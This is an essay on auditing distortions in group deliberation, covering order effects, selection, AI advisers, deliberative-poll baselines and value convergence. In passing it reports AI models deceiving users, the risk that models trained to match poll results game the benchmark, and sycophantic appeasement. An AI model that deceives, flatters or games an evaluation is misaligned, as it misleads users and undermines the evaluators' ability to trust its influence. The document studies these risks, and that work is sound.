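| Test | Arrangement of information | Selection effects | AI advisers | Feedback loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the order | Effects of order | No | Advantage from going first | Loops that early speakers start |
| Run parallel groups | Only if it varies between groups | Only chance differences in who takes part | No, if all groups share them | Loops that start by chance |
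| Exchange advisers | What advisers rank or summarise | No | Unequal advisers; shared errors only with a different or no adviser | Loops that run through an adviser |
| Trace claims | Repetition, but not omission | Dependence on a few sources | Sources that several advisers share | Beliefs that return as evidence |
| Separate status from argument | Who gets a hearing | Unequal influence among those present | Influence that better arguments don't explain | No |

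Selection is the hardest distortion to detect, because the five tests mostly examine people who turned up and claims that somebody made. Auditors could add panels recruited differently, for example on weekday evenings instead of mornings. That would bring in the commuters, but not animals or people not yet born.

### The cost of one test

Suppose the auditors want to know whether reversing the binder raises the share of panels that approve the dam from *p*₁ = 0.5 to *p*₂ = 0.6. They accept a 5 per cent chance of reporting an effect that doesn't exist, and they want an 80 per cent chance (the test's "power") of detecting this one if it does. With *p̄* for the average of the two shares, the number of panels they need for each order is

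*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.842√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent risk and the 0.842 from the 80 per cent power. The answer is about 388 panels per order. With 12 people on each panel, testing one feature of one question would take about 9,300 people across both orders. America in One Room, a national deliberative poll in the United States, had 526 delegates according to Participedia, an online database of public participation. That many people would fill about 22 panels per order, enough to detect a rise from 50 per cent to almost 90 per cent but not a much smaller one.

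Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of people needed, so detecting a rise to 55 per cent would take nearly 38,000. Testing many features also takes more people, because testing 20 harmless ones at the 5 per cent level would produce one false alarm on average. Auditors could keep the risk of any false alarm at about 5 per cent by testing each feature at the 0.25 per cent level, but they would then need about 740 panels per order instead of 388.

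Auditors can save some money by recording each person's opinion, as Farrar and colleagues did, because a panel's single yes or no contains less information. A civilisation of billions could afford these audits for its most important questions, but not for every feature of every debate, so someone would have to choose what to test.

### What every group shares

Suppose undistorted deliberation would lead to some conclusion *r*, but a group reaches *r* + *b* + *e*, where *b* is a distortion shared by all the groups and *e* is one that affects only this group. When auditors subtract one group's conclusion from another's, *b* cancels out. Adding more groups makes the comparison more precise but still doesn't reveal *b*.

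Fishkin, Grönlund and colleagues explain in *Good deliberation regardless of mode?* that the Finnish experiment used the same procedures in all three settings, apart from how people met. Everyone received briefing materials and could question experts. Participants may have favoured a more liberal drug policy because they had learned about it, or because the materials leaned that way. Comparing the three settings can't distinguish these explanations.

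Auditors can vary what the groups share by commissioning rival briefing materials, recruiting in countries with different traditions, and using AI advisers with different training. This works only as long as real alternatives exist. In 1970, no American panel would have known the phrase "sexual harassment", however auditors recruited it. After centuries of shared schooling and AI advisers, a civilisation might have no outsiders left to compare itself with, so it has reason to preserve some independent communities from the start.

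A civilisation also deliberates only once. Auditors can test parts of the process on small panels, but some effects are too slow for a panel to show. For example, the share of the view that spreads 5 per cent better per round rises only from 10 per cent to 10.4 per cent after one round. To detect that rise with the usual 80 per cent power, auditors would have to compare two samples of about 72,000 people each. Simulations can run for any number of rounds, but their results depend on their assumptions.

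### Auditors inside the system

Auditors read the same newspapers as everyone else, went to the same schools and probably use the same AI advisers. This matters most when they make judgements, such as grading arguments or deciding which claims to trace. If they use AI to help, it may share the errors they are looking for. All nine models in Kohli's experiment made some of the same mistakes, so an auditor who used one of them to check another would have approved those shared mistakes.

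Planting errors is one way to measure how much auditors miss. Someone could secretly add 20 double-counted surveys to the materials for a practice panel, since it would be wrong to put false evidence into a real deliberation. If the auditors find 15, they are catching three quarters of errors like these. The test does not measure how well they catch kinds of error that nobody thought to plant.

Audits can also suffer from the selection effects they are supposed to detect. If editors and funders prefer audits that find something dramatic, sloppy auditing may spread as careless research did in Smaldino and McElreath's model. Publishing each audit's plan in advance and reporting null results would reduce the advantage of sloppy audits.

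### When sensitivity is no fault, and stability no proof

Some features of a procedure, such as extra time, should affect the conclusion because they give people better reasons. Auditors therefore need an argument that a feature is irrelevant before they call the difference it makes a distortion. This is hard to argue when the feature is putting premises before conclusions, or letting those with the most at stake speak first. The size of *D* doesn't show whether a feature is irrelevant, since a large *D* may only mean that an improvement worked very well.

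Surviving every test doesn't make a conclusion trustworthy either. Hu and colleagues found that their juries were consistent partly because of group polarization, in which initial majorities hardened into consensus. A jury that always adopted its first majority's view would give highly repeatable verdicts, but discussion would add nothing to them. A consensus can also be stable because everyone has the same blind spot. Passing the tests rules out certain ways of going wrong, which is worth knowing before an irreversible choice, but it isn't direct evidence that the conclusion is right.

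### Who may correct a distortion?

Correcting a distortion means deliberately changing how people reach their conclusions. If the auditors announce that the binder turned panels against the dam, the announcement may turn people in favour of the dam. The person who chooses the remedy also gains some of the power the audit was supposed to guard against. Someone who shuffles only the binders whose order hurts their own side is manipulating the panels, even though each shuffle removes a real bias.

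Spada and Vreeland (2013), in *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, tested moderators' influence on a real group decision and found that they could significantly change participants' attitudes and behaviour by expressing their own views in a limited way. They warn that interest groups could hijack a deliberation this way, and mention research suggesting that perfect neutrality is hard to achieve. Even ArgumentBot, which only adds arguments that a discussion has missed, depends on someone's list of arguments worth adding.

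Some corrections leave less room for abuse than others. Shuffling the binder for each panel removes the shared tilt without anyone having to decide what the vote should have been. Adding nine points to the vote for the dam, because that was the gap between the two orders, would require deciding which order was right. The auditors could also tell the people who choose the remedy how large the effect is, but not which side it helps. That would make it harder for those people to pick a remedy for its result, though in a well-known dispute they could probably guess.

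Fixing the procedure may not be enough if the distortion has already changed what people believe, as seems to have happened in the experiment on X. Undoing that could require showing people material chosen to shift their beliefs back. Whoever chooses the material would have to judge what people would otherwise have believed, and the people whose opinions they want to change have good reason to demand a say. One option is to publish the finding, let each side propose a remedy, and have a randomly chosen panel decide between them, though the panel would need an audit too.

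## Which models of good deliberation could serve as the standard?

To choose a remedy, a panel and the auditors who advise it need some idea of what undistorted deliberation would look like. Reversing the order of the binder raised support for the dam from 44 to 53 per cent, but to call either result biased, the auditors need to know *r*, the share of people who would have voted for the dam if nothing irrelevant had influenced them.

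| If *r* is | Bias with alphabetical order | Bias with reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | +4 points | +13 points |
| 50% | −6 points | +3 points |
| 60% | −16 points | −7 points |

The gap is nine points in every row, so the auditors can't tell which row is true by comparing the two orders. They need a baseline, a standard of undistorted deliberation. Philosophers have mostly proposed lists of conditions that good deliberation would meet. The auditors can use such a list to detect that something went wrong, but not to find a value for *r*. They can get a value from a deliberative poll, but somebody has to argue that the poll should be the standard.

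### Habermas's conditions

In the early 1970s Habermas described an "ideal speech situation", in which only the better argument would prevail. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the four conditions he considered most important:

- Inclusion: the discussion leaves out nobody who could make a relevant contribution.
- Equal voice: everyone has the same chance to contribute.
- Sincerity: participants mean what they say.
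- Freedom from coercion: people agree or disagree because of the strength of the reasons, not because of threats or inducements.

Auditors can check inclusion by comparing the participants with the whole population. They can also collect arguments from people who stayed away and count how many came up in the discussion. Selection effects are the main threat to inclusion, as when the town meets on weekday mornings. AI advisers can also violate inclusion if they all leave out the same argument, since the argument is then missing just as if the person who would have made it were absent.

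But as worded, the condition allows a discussion to ignore chickens and future people, because neither can contribute. *Democracy and the Real Speech Situation* (Estlund, 2006) describes a version of the ideal that gives an equal say to all affected people or their proxies. That would cover future people but not chickens, and auditors would have to judge how well a proxy represents someone who can't object.

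Counting minutes, turns and interruptions measures equal voice only in part. Two camps can have ten minutes each while one has a much better AI adviser. The way information is arranged can also undermine equal voice without changing those counts, as it did in the voting game run by Stewart and colleagues, so auditors would need to record who hears whom as well.

Nobody can observe sincerity directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests comparing what people say with what they do, as with a son who claims to care deeply about his parents but never pays them attention. Auditors could compare what panel members say in public with how they vote in secret. A large gap would suggest that people are repeating whatever seems popular, which can start a feedback loop.

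But people usually remain sincere when deliberation is distorted without anyone manipulating it. A resident who joins an information cascade, for example, means what she says. Habermas also wanted participants to be free of self-deception, which is central to his idea of systematically distorted communication. A secret ballot wouldn't reveal self-deception, since someone like Klemperer's pharmacist would probably have voted the way she spoke.

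The two encyclopedias word the last condition differently, and the difference matters for an audit. The Stanford version requires a process with no sources of coercion, which the alphabetical binder satisfies because it doesn't coerce anyone. In the other version, people must be moved by the strength of the reasons, and the binder fails because the readers' tiredness helped to decide the vote. Only this broader version is much use against distortion that nobody causes by manipulation. Auditors could use the tests of order and status to look for violations. An AI adviser that persuades through the number of its claims would also violate the broader condition, as would a loop in which people treat popularity as evidence.

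Even a group that met all four conditions could reach the wrong conclusion. When the town counted one flood survey twice, nobody had to be absent, silenced, insincere or under pressure, and people responded to the evidence as they understood it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the four conditions cover only the process of persuasion, one of three aspects of argument that Habermas considered. The others are the procedure, which includes answering relevant challenges, and the product, which is the reasons themselves and how well they support the conclusion. The double count is a flaw in the product. Tougher questioning might have exposed it, but a baseline that covered only the process would not reveal it if nobody asked where the farmers got their figure.

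### Cohen's procedure

In *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy* (1989), the American philosopher Joshua Cohen describes a related ideal, which he calls the "ideal deliberative procedure." It is free and reasoned, treats its participants as equals, and aims at a consensus that everyone has reason to accept. If the participants can't reach consensus, they vote. They are formally equal, in that the rules treat everyone alike, and substantively equal, in that differences in power and resources don't affect their chances to contribute.

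| Condition | What auditors could measure | What could violate it |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom: prior norms don't bind the participants, and they can act on their conclusion | Whether panels reach a different conclusion when they may reopen earlier decisions | Information architecture that makes early votes binding; a feedback loop that locks in a belief |
| Reasons: people defend proposals with reasons, and these settle the outcome | Whether people's preferences change along with their views on the relevant considerations | Rankings that reward popularity; AI advisers that persuade by volume |
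| Formal equality | Who may speak, propose and vote under the rules | A rule that gives only one camp access to an AI adviser |
| Substantive equality | Whether money, education or a better AI adviser gets someone a better hearing | Selection by who is free on weekday mornings; unequal AI advisers |
| Aim of consensus | How many people agree, and how many would still agree if they learned that others had copied one another | Feedback loops that produce agreement without new reasons |

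To check the condition about reasons, auditors could give people a survey like the one in *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026), a critique of language models in democratic debate. Before and after a discussion, each AI agent in that paper rates how far it agrees with a list of considerations, then ranks several policies. If a panel starts to prefer the dam while its views on floods, costs and the graveyard stay the same, something other than those considerations may have changed its mind. But the survey would probably not detect the effect of the badly ordered binder, which changes people's views on the considerations as well as their preferences. It would also miss any consideration left off the list.

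The distinction between formal and substantive equality is useful because most agentless distortion can occur under fair rules. Anyone may attend the weekday meetings, and anyone may buy the better AI adviser, so someone auditing only the rules would find nothing wrong with either.

### Equal time, unequal hearing

Some critics think that even a fair-looking discussion among equals can exclude people. The political scientist Lynn Sanders objected in 1997 that theories of deliberation assume participants respect one another without investigating whether they do. The philosopher Iris Marion Young argued in *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000) that the usual model of deliberation favours one idea of what a good argument sounds like. This disadvantages people who communicate in other ways, who often already have less power.

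Suppose everyone at the dam meeting gets three minutes. An engineer presents a table of costs, and a farmer talks about the day he buried his mother in the valley. The panel thanks the farmer and spends the next hour discussing the table. Auditors who measured speaking time would judge the meeting equal. If they also graded the two arguments and shared the panel's preference for tables, they would conclude that the farmer had little influence because he had argued badly.

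Auditors could test for this by having an actor present the same objection as a story to some panels and as a list of reasons to others. If the list had more effect, the style of the argument mattered. That still might not be a distortion, because a story can convey something about losing a grave that a list leaves out, or can make a weak objection sound strong. *Deliberative Distortions?* reports some evidence that privileged members don't usually dominate deliberative polls, but didn't compare styles of speech.

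Many deliberative theorists have since accepted stories, humour and other ways of speaking as part of deliberation. This answers some of Young's criticism, but it makes the baseline harder to apply, because auditors then have to judge whether a moving story also gives people a reason.

### An ideal nobody can reach

A simpler objection is that no real discussion has ever met these conditions, and Habermas agreed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, real discussions can rarely achieve full inclusion, equality and freedom from coercion, and no one can ever confirm that they have. Habermas later thought the phrase "ideal speech situation" was misleading because it suggested a state that real discussions had to match or at least approach.

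He instead treated the conditions as assumptions people must make when they argue seriously. If they look carefully and find no obvious exclusion, suppressed arguments, manipulation or self-deception, they may regard the outcome as reasonable for now. If they later discover a violation, they have grounds to doubt it. This suits an audit, since auditors are better at finding faults than at proving there are none. However, auditors can only use this approach to decide when to distrust a result, and would need another way to work out what the result should have been.

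Cohen went further and wrote that institutions should mirror the ideal procedure as far as possible. Estlund thinks this would be a mistake for society as a whole. He imagines three people who each break a rule of ideal deliberation. A small publisher who prints poems by himself and his friends has unequal access to an audience. An anarchist who thinks states are illegitimate won't address the common question of what is best for her country. A filmmaker changes millions of minds without giving reasons. Yet a society without such people would have fewer ideas to deliberate about, and in a long reflection that loss could accumulate for centuries.

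Estlund's other objection is that removing one departure from the ideal can make the result worse if others remain. Suppose *r* is 50 per cent. The order of the binder's contents lowers support for the dam by 6 points, and the better AI adviser used by the dam's supporters raises it by 6, so the panel splits evenly. If auditors fix the binder but not the advisers, support rises to 56 per cent, which is further from the undistorted result even though the process is closer to the ideal.

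Estlund would therefore use the ideal as a template to spot departures from it, and would sometimes answer one departure with another. If money gives one side an unfair advantage in public debate, for example, the other side may be entitled to use disruptive protest, within limits. He would keep stricter rules for formal bodies such as legislatures, partly because people can take their ideas elsewhere. But to choose a second departure of the right size, someone has to know how far the first moved opinion, which again requires an estimate of *r*. Opponents may also respond with a further departure of their own, a risk Estlund acknowledges.

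Hammond (2025) argues in *Deliberative Democracy Without Deliberation* that supporters and critics often misread Habermas by treating his ideal as a blueprint for meetings. On Hammond's reading, deliberative democracy is a political culture in which citizens expect those with power to justify themselves and keep challenging them when they don't. People who believe in equal discussion and can see that they don't have it have a reason to object. Young's and Sanders's criticisms then apply to a certain kind of organised discussion, but not to deliberative democracy itself. Hammond worries that organised forums such as citizens' assemblies can do harm, because they tend to work on problems their sponsors chose and may give the appearance of democracy without a critical public.

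If Hammond is right, auditors should look beyond individual meetings and ask whether a society notices and corrects its mistakes. They could record how long a well-founded objection takes to get a serious answer, or how often people reopen a settled question after new evidence appears. This standard seems to suit a long reflection better than any standard for a weekend meeting. But Hammond is mainly concerned with domination, and the alphabetical binder doesn't help anyone dominate others. People can also argue constantly and still share an error if they all consult AI advisers that make it.

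### The deliberative poll as a working standard

A deliberative poll can estimate *r*, which conditions alone can't do. The estimate is meant to show what the public would think if it had more time and better information. The poll's random sampling, balanced materials and lack of a group verdict also guard against several distortions that the ideals are meant to exclude.

In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) use deliberative polls as a baseline for judging AI's influence on opinion. They argue that people who disagree about where opinion should move might still agree on a legitimate way of moving it. If conversations with an AI change opinions in much the same way as deliberative polls do, that is some reason to regard the AI's influence as benign, while a large difference should prompt an investigation into its cause.

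They took their baseline from four American polls that Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran between 2019 and 2023, each with 393 to 962 participants. From these they chose 65 proposals on 12 topics. Half the topics were about chatbots, such as whether they should be as human-like as possible. The others were about taxes, benefits, voting and energy, with proposals such as paying every adult $1,000 a month and making election day a holiday.

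The researchers then recruited 4,088 Americans through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Everyone rated the proposals on one topic from 0 to 10, talked to a chatbot and rated the proposals again. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a topic and to one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. About three quarters discussed their topic, and the rest, the control group, talked about travel. The researchers did not instruct the models to persuade anyone. In the policy conversations, they told the models only not to reveal which model they were. These conversations lasted ten minutes on average.

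About 44 per cent of the people who discussed their topic said the conversation had changed their views. The average change in a rating, in either direction, was 0.94 points on the American political questions and 1.30 on the chatbot questions.

In their main analysis, Hewitt and colleagues compared each proposal's average change after the AI conversations with its average change in the earlier poll. The two were positively correlated for both the political questions (*p* = 0.02) and the chatbot questions (*p* = 0.01), so proposals that gained support in the polls tended to do better after the AI conversations too. The correlation remained significant when they separately analyzed people with different party loyalties or initial attitudes. They found no significant correlation in the control group (*p* = 0.46 and 0.26), which suggests that discussing the topic mattered. But the control group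 was only about a third as large, so a real correlation would have been harder to detect.

A correlation can also hide a bias that affects every proposal equally. Suppose a poll changes the average ratings of four proposals by +1.0, +0.5, 0 and −0.5 points, and an AI adviser changes them by +1.5, +1.0, +0.5 and 0. The correlation is perfect, although the adviser's change is half a point more favourable than the poll's for every proposal. This could matter in practice, since none of the six models in the Swedish study by Bruinsma and colleagues wrote mainly against any proposal when the prompt was neutral. To catch such a bias, auditors would have to compare the size of the changes as well as their pattern.

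### Similar models, different spread

Hewitt and colleagues found no significant overall differences between the six models' effects on opinion. They ran a separate test for each of the 12 topics. Only emissions targets showed a significant difference (*p* = 0.01), and it was no longer significant after they corrected for the number of tests. If the models had identical effects, 12 tests would produce at least one *p*-value that low about one time in nine.

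This doesn't show that the models had the same effect. On average, only about 43 people discussed a given topic with a given model. If individual changes on a proposal had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a direct comparison of two models would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.9 points, which is nearly as large as the average change on the political questions. Smaller differences would be harder to detect, but could still matter if millions of people used the models.

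Participants rated DeepSeek's answers as accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and gave GPT-5 lower ratings on most of these qualities. Yet the two models had similar effects on opinion, as far as the experiment could detect, so users' ratings of an AI adviser may reveal little about its influence on them.

The AI conversations differed most from the polls in their effect on polarization. The researchers measured polarization by the standard deviation of all the ratings, which shows how spread out they were, and by the party gap, which is the difference between the average Democratic and Republican ratings.

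| Measure | Change in the deliberative polls | Change after the AI conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | −0.13 | +0.11 on political questions, +0.10 on chatbot questions |
| Party gap | −0.31 (*p* = 0.02) | +0.03 (*p* = 0.71) |

The standard deviation rose significantly after the AI conversations (*p* < 0.01), but the rise did not differ significantly from the change among people who had talked about travel (*p* = 0.07), so some of it may be unrelated to discussing the issues. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that a short AI conversation brings people's views closer together as a deliberative poll does, but only weak evidence that it moves them further apart.

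Hewitt and colleagues suggest that people may have heard what they wanted to hear from the models, while poll participants had to face people who disagreed with them. They did not test this explanation. If it is right, it would be worrying in a long reflection, because an AI adviser could move average opinion in the same direction as a good discussion while leaving each camp more comfortable with its own view.

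### How far the polls can serve as a standard

The paper concludes that the models' influence seems broadly desirable. This conclusion depends on how much authority the polls deserve, and Hewitt and colleagues discuss four limits.

Experts choose what goes into the briefing materials, and no choice is completely free of bias. If the experts and the models learned from similar sources, both could move opinion the same way for the same bad reason, and their agreement would be falsely reassuring. The models might even have learned from the polls' published results.

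Deliberative polling comes from Western liberal democracy, and people in communitarian or Confucian traditions may have a different view of what counts as good influence. All the data came from Americans. Polls in other countries would show whether the results hold there, but they wouldn't settle whether a random sample of equal individuals is the right group to consult.

Polls also go out of date. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed since the last suitable poll, and they expect many of their 65 proposals to need new polls soon. A society reflecting for centuries would have to renew its baseline repeatedly, and participants in later polls might have grown up with the AI advisers that the polls were meant to help evaluate.

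Finally, an AI might sometimes inform people better than a poll does. If it draws on a flood study that the briefing materials omitted, it may with good reason move people in the opposite direction from the poll. Hewitt and colleagues therefore recommend investigating large disagreements individually, especially when one benefits the company that made the model. They also advise against training models to match the polls. A model trained that way could learn to reproduce the polls' results without giving people good reasons, and its score would no longer be independent evidence about its influence.

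The experiment can also miss effects on the group as a whole, because each participant talked to a chatbot alone and then answered alone. If every conversation about the dam moved people exactly as a deliberative poll would, the AI adviser would get a perfect score, even if everyone came away with the same three arguments and the town never heard a fourth. The experiment also could not show people mistaking one another's AI-assisted opinions for independent evidence, or later models being trained on them. To study such effects, researchers could run many separate deliberative polls over several months, let people in half of the polls consult AI advisers between meetings, and compare the range of arguments as well as the final votes.

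## Can there be a standard if no way of deliberating is neutral?

The organisers of a deliberative poll decide how long it lasts, who attends and what people do between meetings. For a weekend poll about a dam, most of these decisions probably matter little. Over centuries of reflection on what is worth wanting, any of them could change the answer, and some have no neutral option.

### Designing a place to think

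In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Lukas Gloor, who writes on moral anti-realism, imagines the conditions in which he would most like to work out his values. He would live somewhere comfortable, such as a mansion on a lake, with a superintelligent AI adviser that would answer questions and run experiments in virtual reality. It could show him what he would have come to believe if he had read the same philosophers in a different order. When he had finished, he would give the adviser a precise statement of his values.

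Even here, he would have to make judgment calls. If he reflects alone, loneliness and boredom may affect his conclusions. If he invites other people, he may start wanting their approval or sympathising with their values. Removing competition for status might make his thinking more careful. But competition may keep people from adopting values they could never live by, so without it their views could become more extreme.

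The absence of urgent causes is a less obvious problem. Gloor quotes the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, who wrote that changing the world takes a kind of desperation, in which you would devote your life to the world's hundredth biggest problem if 99 bigger ones didn't come first. In the mansion, the outside world is paused and nobody needs rescuing, so reflection may feel more like finally writing a novel than like a mission. A long reflection would be similar, since it is supposed to begin only once humanity is safe. People who grew up in it might never form the commitments that emergencies produced in earlier reformers.

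The adviser is a further difficulty because, even if its designers want it to be neutral, it has to phrase its advice in some way and use some method to do philosophy.

These choices are harder to judge than the order of the binder. People could reasonably disagree about whether urgency helps people see what matters or clouds their judgment. If auditors found that groups reflecting with and without urgent causes reached different conclusions, they would still have to argue about which group had reflected under better conditions.

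### What a better version of you would want

According to one popular view, what is valuable for you is whatever you would value after an ideal process of reflection, perhaps with all the facts and unlimited time. If that is right, the conclusion an ideally reflective panel would reach gives auditors a baseline in principle. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, finds this view attractive but doubts that anyone can say which process is ideal.

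Suppose a novel with no falsehoods or logical errors regularly turns its readers into egoists. You are an altruist, and you learn that it would convert you too. Would your ideal way of deliberating include reading it? You might call the novel brainwashing before you read it, but afterwards you would say it had opened your eyes.

Under one test, a method of persuasion is suspect if it would have worked for any message. But people grow attached to whichever town they grow up in, and few would call that brainwashing. The test also allows the novel if it persuades people because of what it says.

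Carlsmith considers three ways to choose the process. The first is to find one that is best whatever you think. The obvious candidate is giving you all the facts, but facts don't determine how to weigh a strong intuition against a simple theory. A mind that knew everything might also be too alien to trust. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light and can't explain why. The second is to use whatever process you now favour, but you may be torn between several, and you could never be wrong about the one you chose. The third is to use the process you would favour if you were idealised. This is circular, like telling a group that can't agree on a voting rule to use the rule that the best voting rule would select.

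He concludes that people must partly create their values instead of discovering them. Idealised selves can still serve as advisers, and they might agree on many things. For example, hardly any of them would devote their lives to eating bricks.

### Distortion with and without moral facts

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if there are no objective moral facts, both ethics and the process of idealisation have "free parameters", meaning questions that consistency and factual knowledge leave open. Suppose two people reflect for years and both become classical utilitarians, who hold that only happiness matters. They still have to agree on which experiences are happiest and which kinds of brain or machine produce them most efficiently. Similar questions arise about how to idealise, such as how much consistency matters and how far reflection may take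 someone from her original views.

Whether such questions have correct answers depends on whether some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks, as moral realism holds. Suppose two similar societies reflect for a thousand years. One concludes that humanity should fill the galaxies with people, and the other that it should leave them empty.

If realism is true and the question has one answer, at least one society is wrong, even if nobody can tell which. But an undistorted process may not reach the truth either. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the correct moral view might strike most people as alien, so people might avoid learning it, or believe it without acting on it. A distortion could also push a society toward the right answer by luck. So auditors who report a distortion would have to say whether they mean that a society reached the wrong conclusion or that something irrelevant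 influenced its conclusion.

If anti-realism is true, both societies may have developed their values in legitimate ways. Gloor compares them to a marathon runner and a sprinter, who train for very different bodies without either misunderstanding what fitness is. He calls someone's values "under-defined" if nothing about her determines a unique set of values as hers. He also says that when repeated reflection gives different results, this suggests that the way people reflect is somehow unreliable. The two societies could have reached different conclusions because their values are under-defined or because their reflection is unreliable, and the difference alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

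Deliberation can be distorted even if there are no moral facts. A town that counts one flood survey twice has made a factual mistake on any view of ethics. And if everyone on a panel agrees that alphabetical order shouldn't affect their decision, its influence is a fault by their own standards. Under moral anti-realism, though, auditors who call a process distorted have to say whose standards it violates.

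### The regress

To judge whether the dam panel deliberated well, the town needs a standard, and somebody has to choose it, presumably after a discussion. That discussion would also have an order, a set of participants and perhaps some AI advisers, so it might be distorted too. Checking it would require another standard, chosen the same way, and so on.

The town could try to stop the regress by asking whether people who have gone through a procedure endorse it. Suppose some panels hear engineers first and others hear residents first, and the auditors then ask each panel which order the town should adopt. The first group has learned to look for figures and the second to ask what the valley means to people, so each chooses the order it experienced. Both orders pass the test. As Carlsmith points out, even brainwashing could pass, because it could leave people convinced that it had helped them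 see clearly.

Adding more checks doesn't solve the problem. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of himself spending a thousand years on each step of his reasoning, then wonders why not a hundred copies, or a billion years.

The regress shows that no standard is beyond question, but some standards can still be useful. People had no perfect thermometer to check the first ones against, but they improved them by comparing instruments that worked in different ways. This was possible because there was a temperature to measure. Comparing ways of deliberating will help similarly only if good reasoning tends to lead people to the same conclusions.

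### Does good reasoning converge?

In a *Dialogue* (2026) with the more sceptical Gabriel Alfour, the AI safety researcher known as davidad argues that recent language models have found a "natural abstraction" of good, meaning a concept that many different minds would arrive at because it fits how things are. He thinks this happened at some level of ability between GPT-4's and Claude Opus 4.5's. In his view, the most efficient way for a system to become strategically capable involves learning nearly all human concepts and finding more coherent versions of them.

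Davidad agrees that models often deceive their users, and he doesn't claim that they reliably behave well. He compares them to a student who understands calculus but still makes mistakes in an exam. He points out that people could calculate the area of a circle many centuries before anyone formally defined an integral. So the lack of an agreed definition of good doesn't show that there is nothing to define.

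Alfour replies that if morality were like integration, whole classes of moral problems would have known solutions, but many great thinkers explored sincerely and never converged. Davidad accepts this for human lifetimes but expects convergence over longer periods. In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, a conversation he published with Vals, he grants that people's values depend on the path they took, but predicts that those values will converge if reflection goes far enough. He expects independent minds to agree on compassion and on avoiding coercion, though not on "one man, one vote". If he is right, the regress does little harm, because reflection would eventually correct a poor choice of standard.

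The evidence so far is thin. Davidad says his confidence returned over the past year because of his conversations with language models, though he knows some people will find this suspicious. A forum post, *preliminary evidence for value convergence in ai models*, describes a test in which one small model disagreed with those that converged. The small model recognised the interests of beings called the Veth, then recommended exploiting them. According to the post, this fits the idea that more capable models converge. But capable models learn from much of the same text, and Kim and colleagues found that they share more of their errors, so they might agree about the Veth whether or not there is a natural concept of good. A better test would use models trained on the writings of very different cultures.

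In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) reject what they call the "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the idea that under ideal conditions, rational agents who keep talking will eventually agree on a single ethics. They compare it to Euclid's parallel axiom, which geometers can replace to get a different but consistent geometry. In their view, people can likewise think about AI safety without assuming convergence.

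Leibo and colleagues have two main reasons for doing so. One is that some disagreements seem to persist even when people have more education, information and time to think. The other is that people absorb their culture's rules without knowing which ones matter for cooperation, so they can't easily tell which of their moral convictions other cultures might share. Leibo and colleagues therefore think of society as a patchwork quilt, an image they take from the philosopher Richard Rorty. In their view, courts, legislatures and habits of compromise hold it together, rather than shared values.

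This is a good reason not to take convergence for granted, but it doesn't refute the optimists, who have in mind far better conditions than anyone has yet experienced. Leibo and colleagues themselves say that people should study empirically whether humanity's conversation leads to the truth.

Such a study would be hard to do early on. MacAskill and Moorhouse picture moral reflection as a partly random walk. Walkers who start from the same spot are still close together after ten metres, whichever way they went, but may be far apart after a hundred miles. Suppose everyone starts with the same view, and each round of reflection independently shifts each person's view by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. If nothing draws people together, the standard deviation of their views after *t* rounds is √*t*. If each round also closes a tenth of the gap between each person's view and some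 common view, it is √((1 − 0.81ᵗ)/0.19).

| Rounds of reflection | Spread with no common view | Spread with a common view |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| 25 | 5.0 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 2.3 |

The two cases look much the same after five rounds but are easy to tell apart after a hundred. Even then, a society that saw its disagreements level off would know only that something was drawing people together. It could be the truth or an error that all its AI advisers share.

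### Conclusions that survive many procedures

If a society can't count on convergence, it could accept only the conclusions that people reach under many different procedures. Suppose the town tries four:

| Procedure | Build the dam | Rehouse anyone it floods out |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers speak first | 58% | 91% |
| Residents speak first | 43% | 94% |
| Online discussion | 51% | 88% |
| Different AI adviser | 47% | 90% |

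The auditors could report that support for rehousing people stays between 88 and 94 per cent, while the majority on the dam depends on the procedure. They wouldn't have to decide which procedure is neutral or estimate what an undistorted panel would say.

But somebody has to decide which procedures belong on the list. Almost no conclusion will survive if the list includes a cult's initiation ceremony, and almost any will if it includes only minor variations on one method. A longer list also makes the test stricter. Suppose a conclusion is right, and each reasonable procedure independently has a 90 per cent chance of reaching it. The chance that all of them do is 59 per cent with five procedures and 12 per cent with twenty. The auditors could require that most procedures reach the conclusion instead of all, but then they would need to choose how many.

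The conclusions that survive a test of robustness may also be the least controversial ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine two moral views that each list improvements to the world in order of priority. Both lists begin with curing diseases and ending extreme poverty. Much further down, they conflict, because the best future according to one view rules out the best future according to the other. A society would hold a long reflection largely to deal with conflicts like this, and a test of robustness might not help resolve them.

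### Influences that people would accept

Auditors could instead tell people what influenced them and ask whether they accept that influence. Suppose they tell a panel that the order of the material in the binder changed the vote by nine points, and that a farmer's story about his mother's grave changed it by five. Hardly anyone would say that the order should have counted, but many might say that the story should. The auditors could then report the effect of the order as distortion and the effect of the story as persuasion, without deciding what counts as a reason themselves.

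*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) proposes a similar condition for AI systems. When an AI changes its view during a conversation, the user should be able to tell whether it found a better reason or was trying to appease her.

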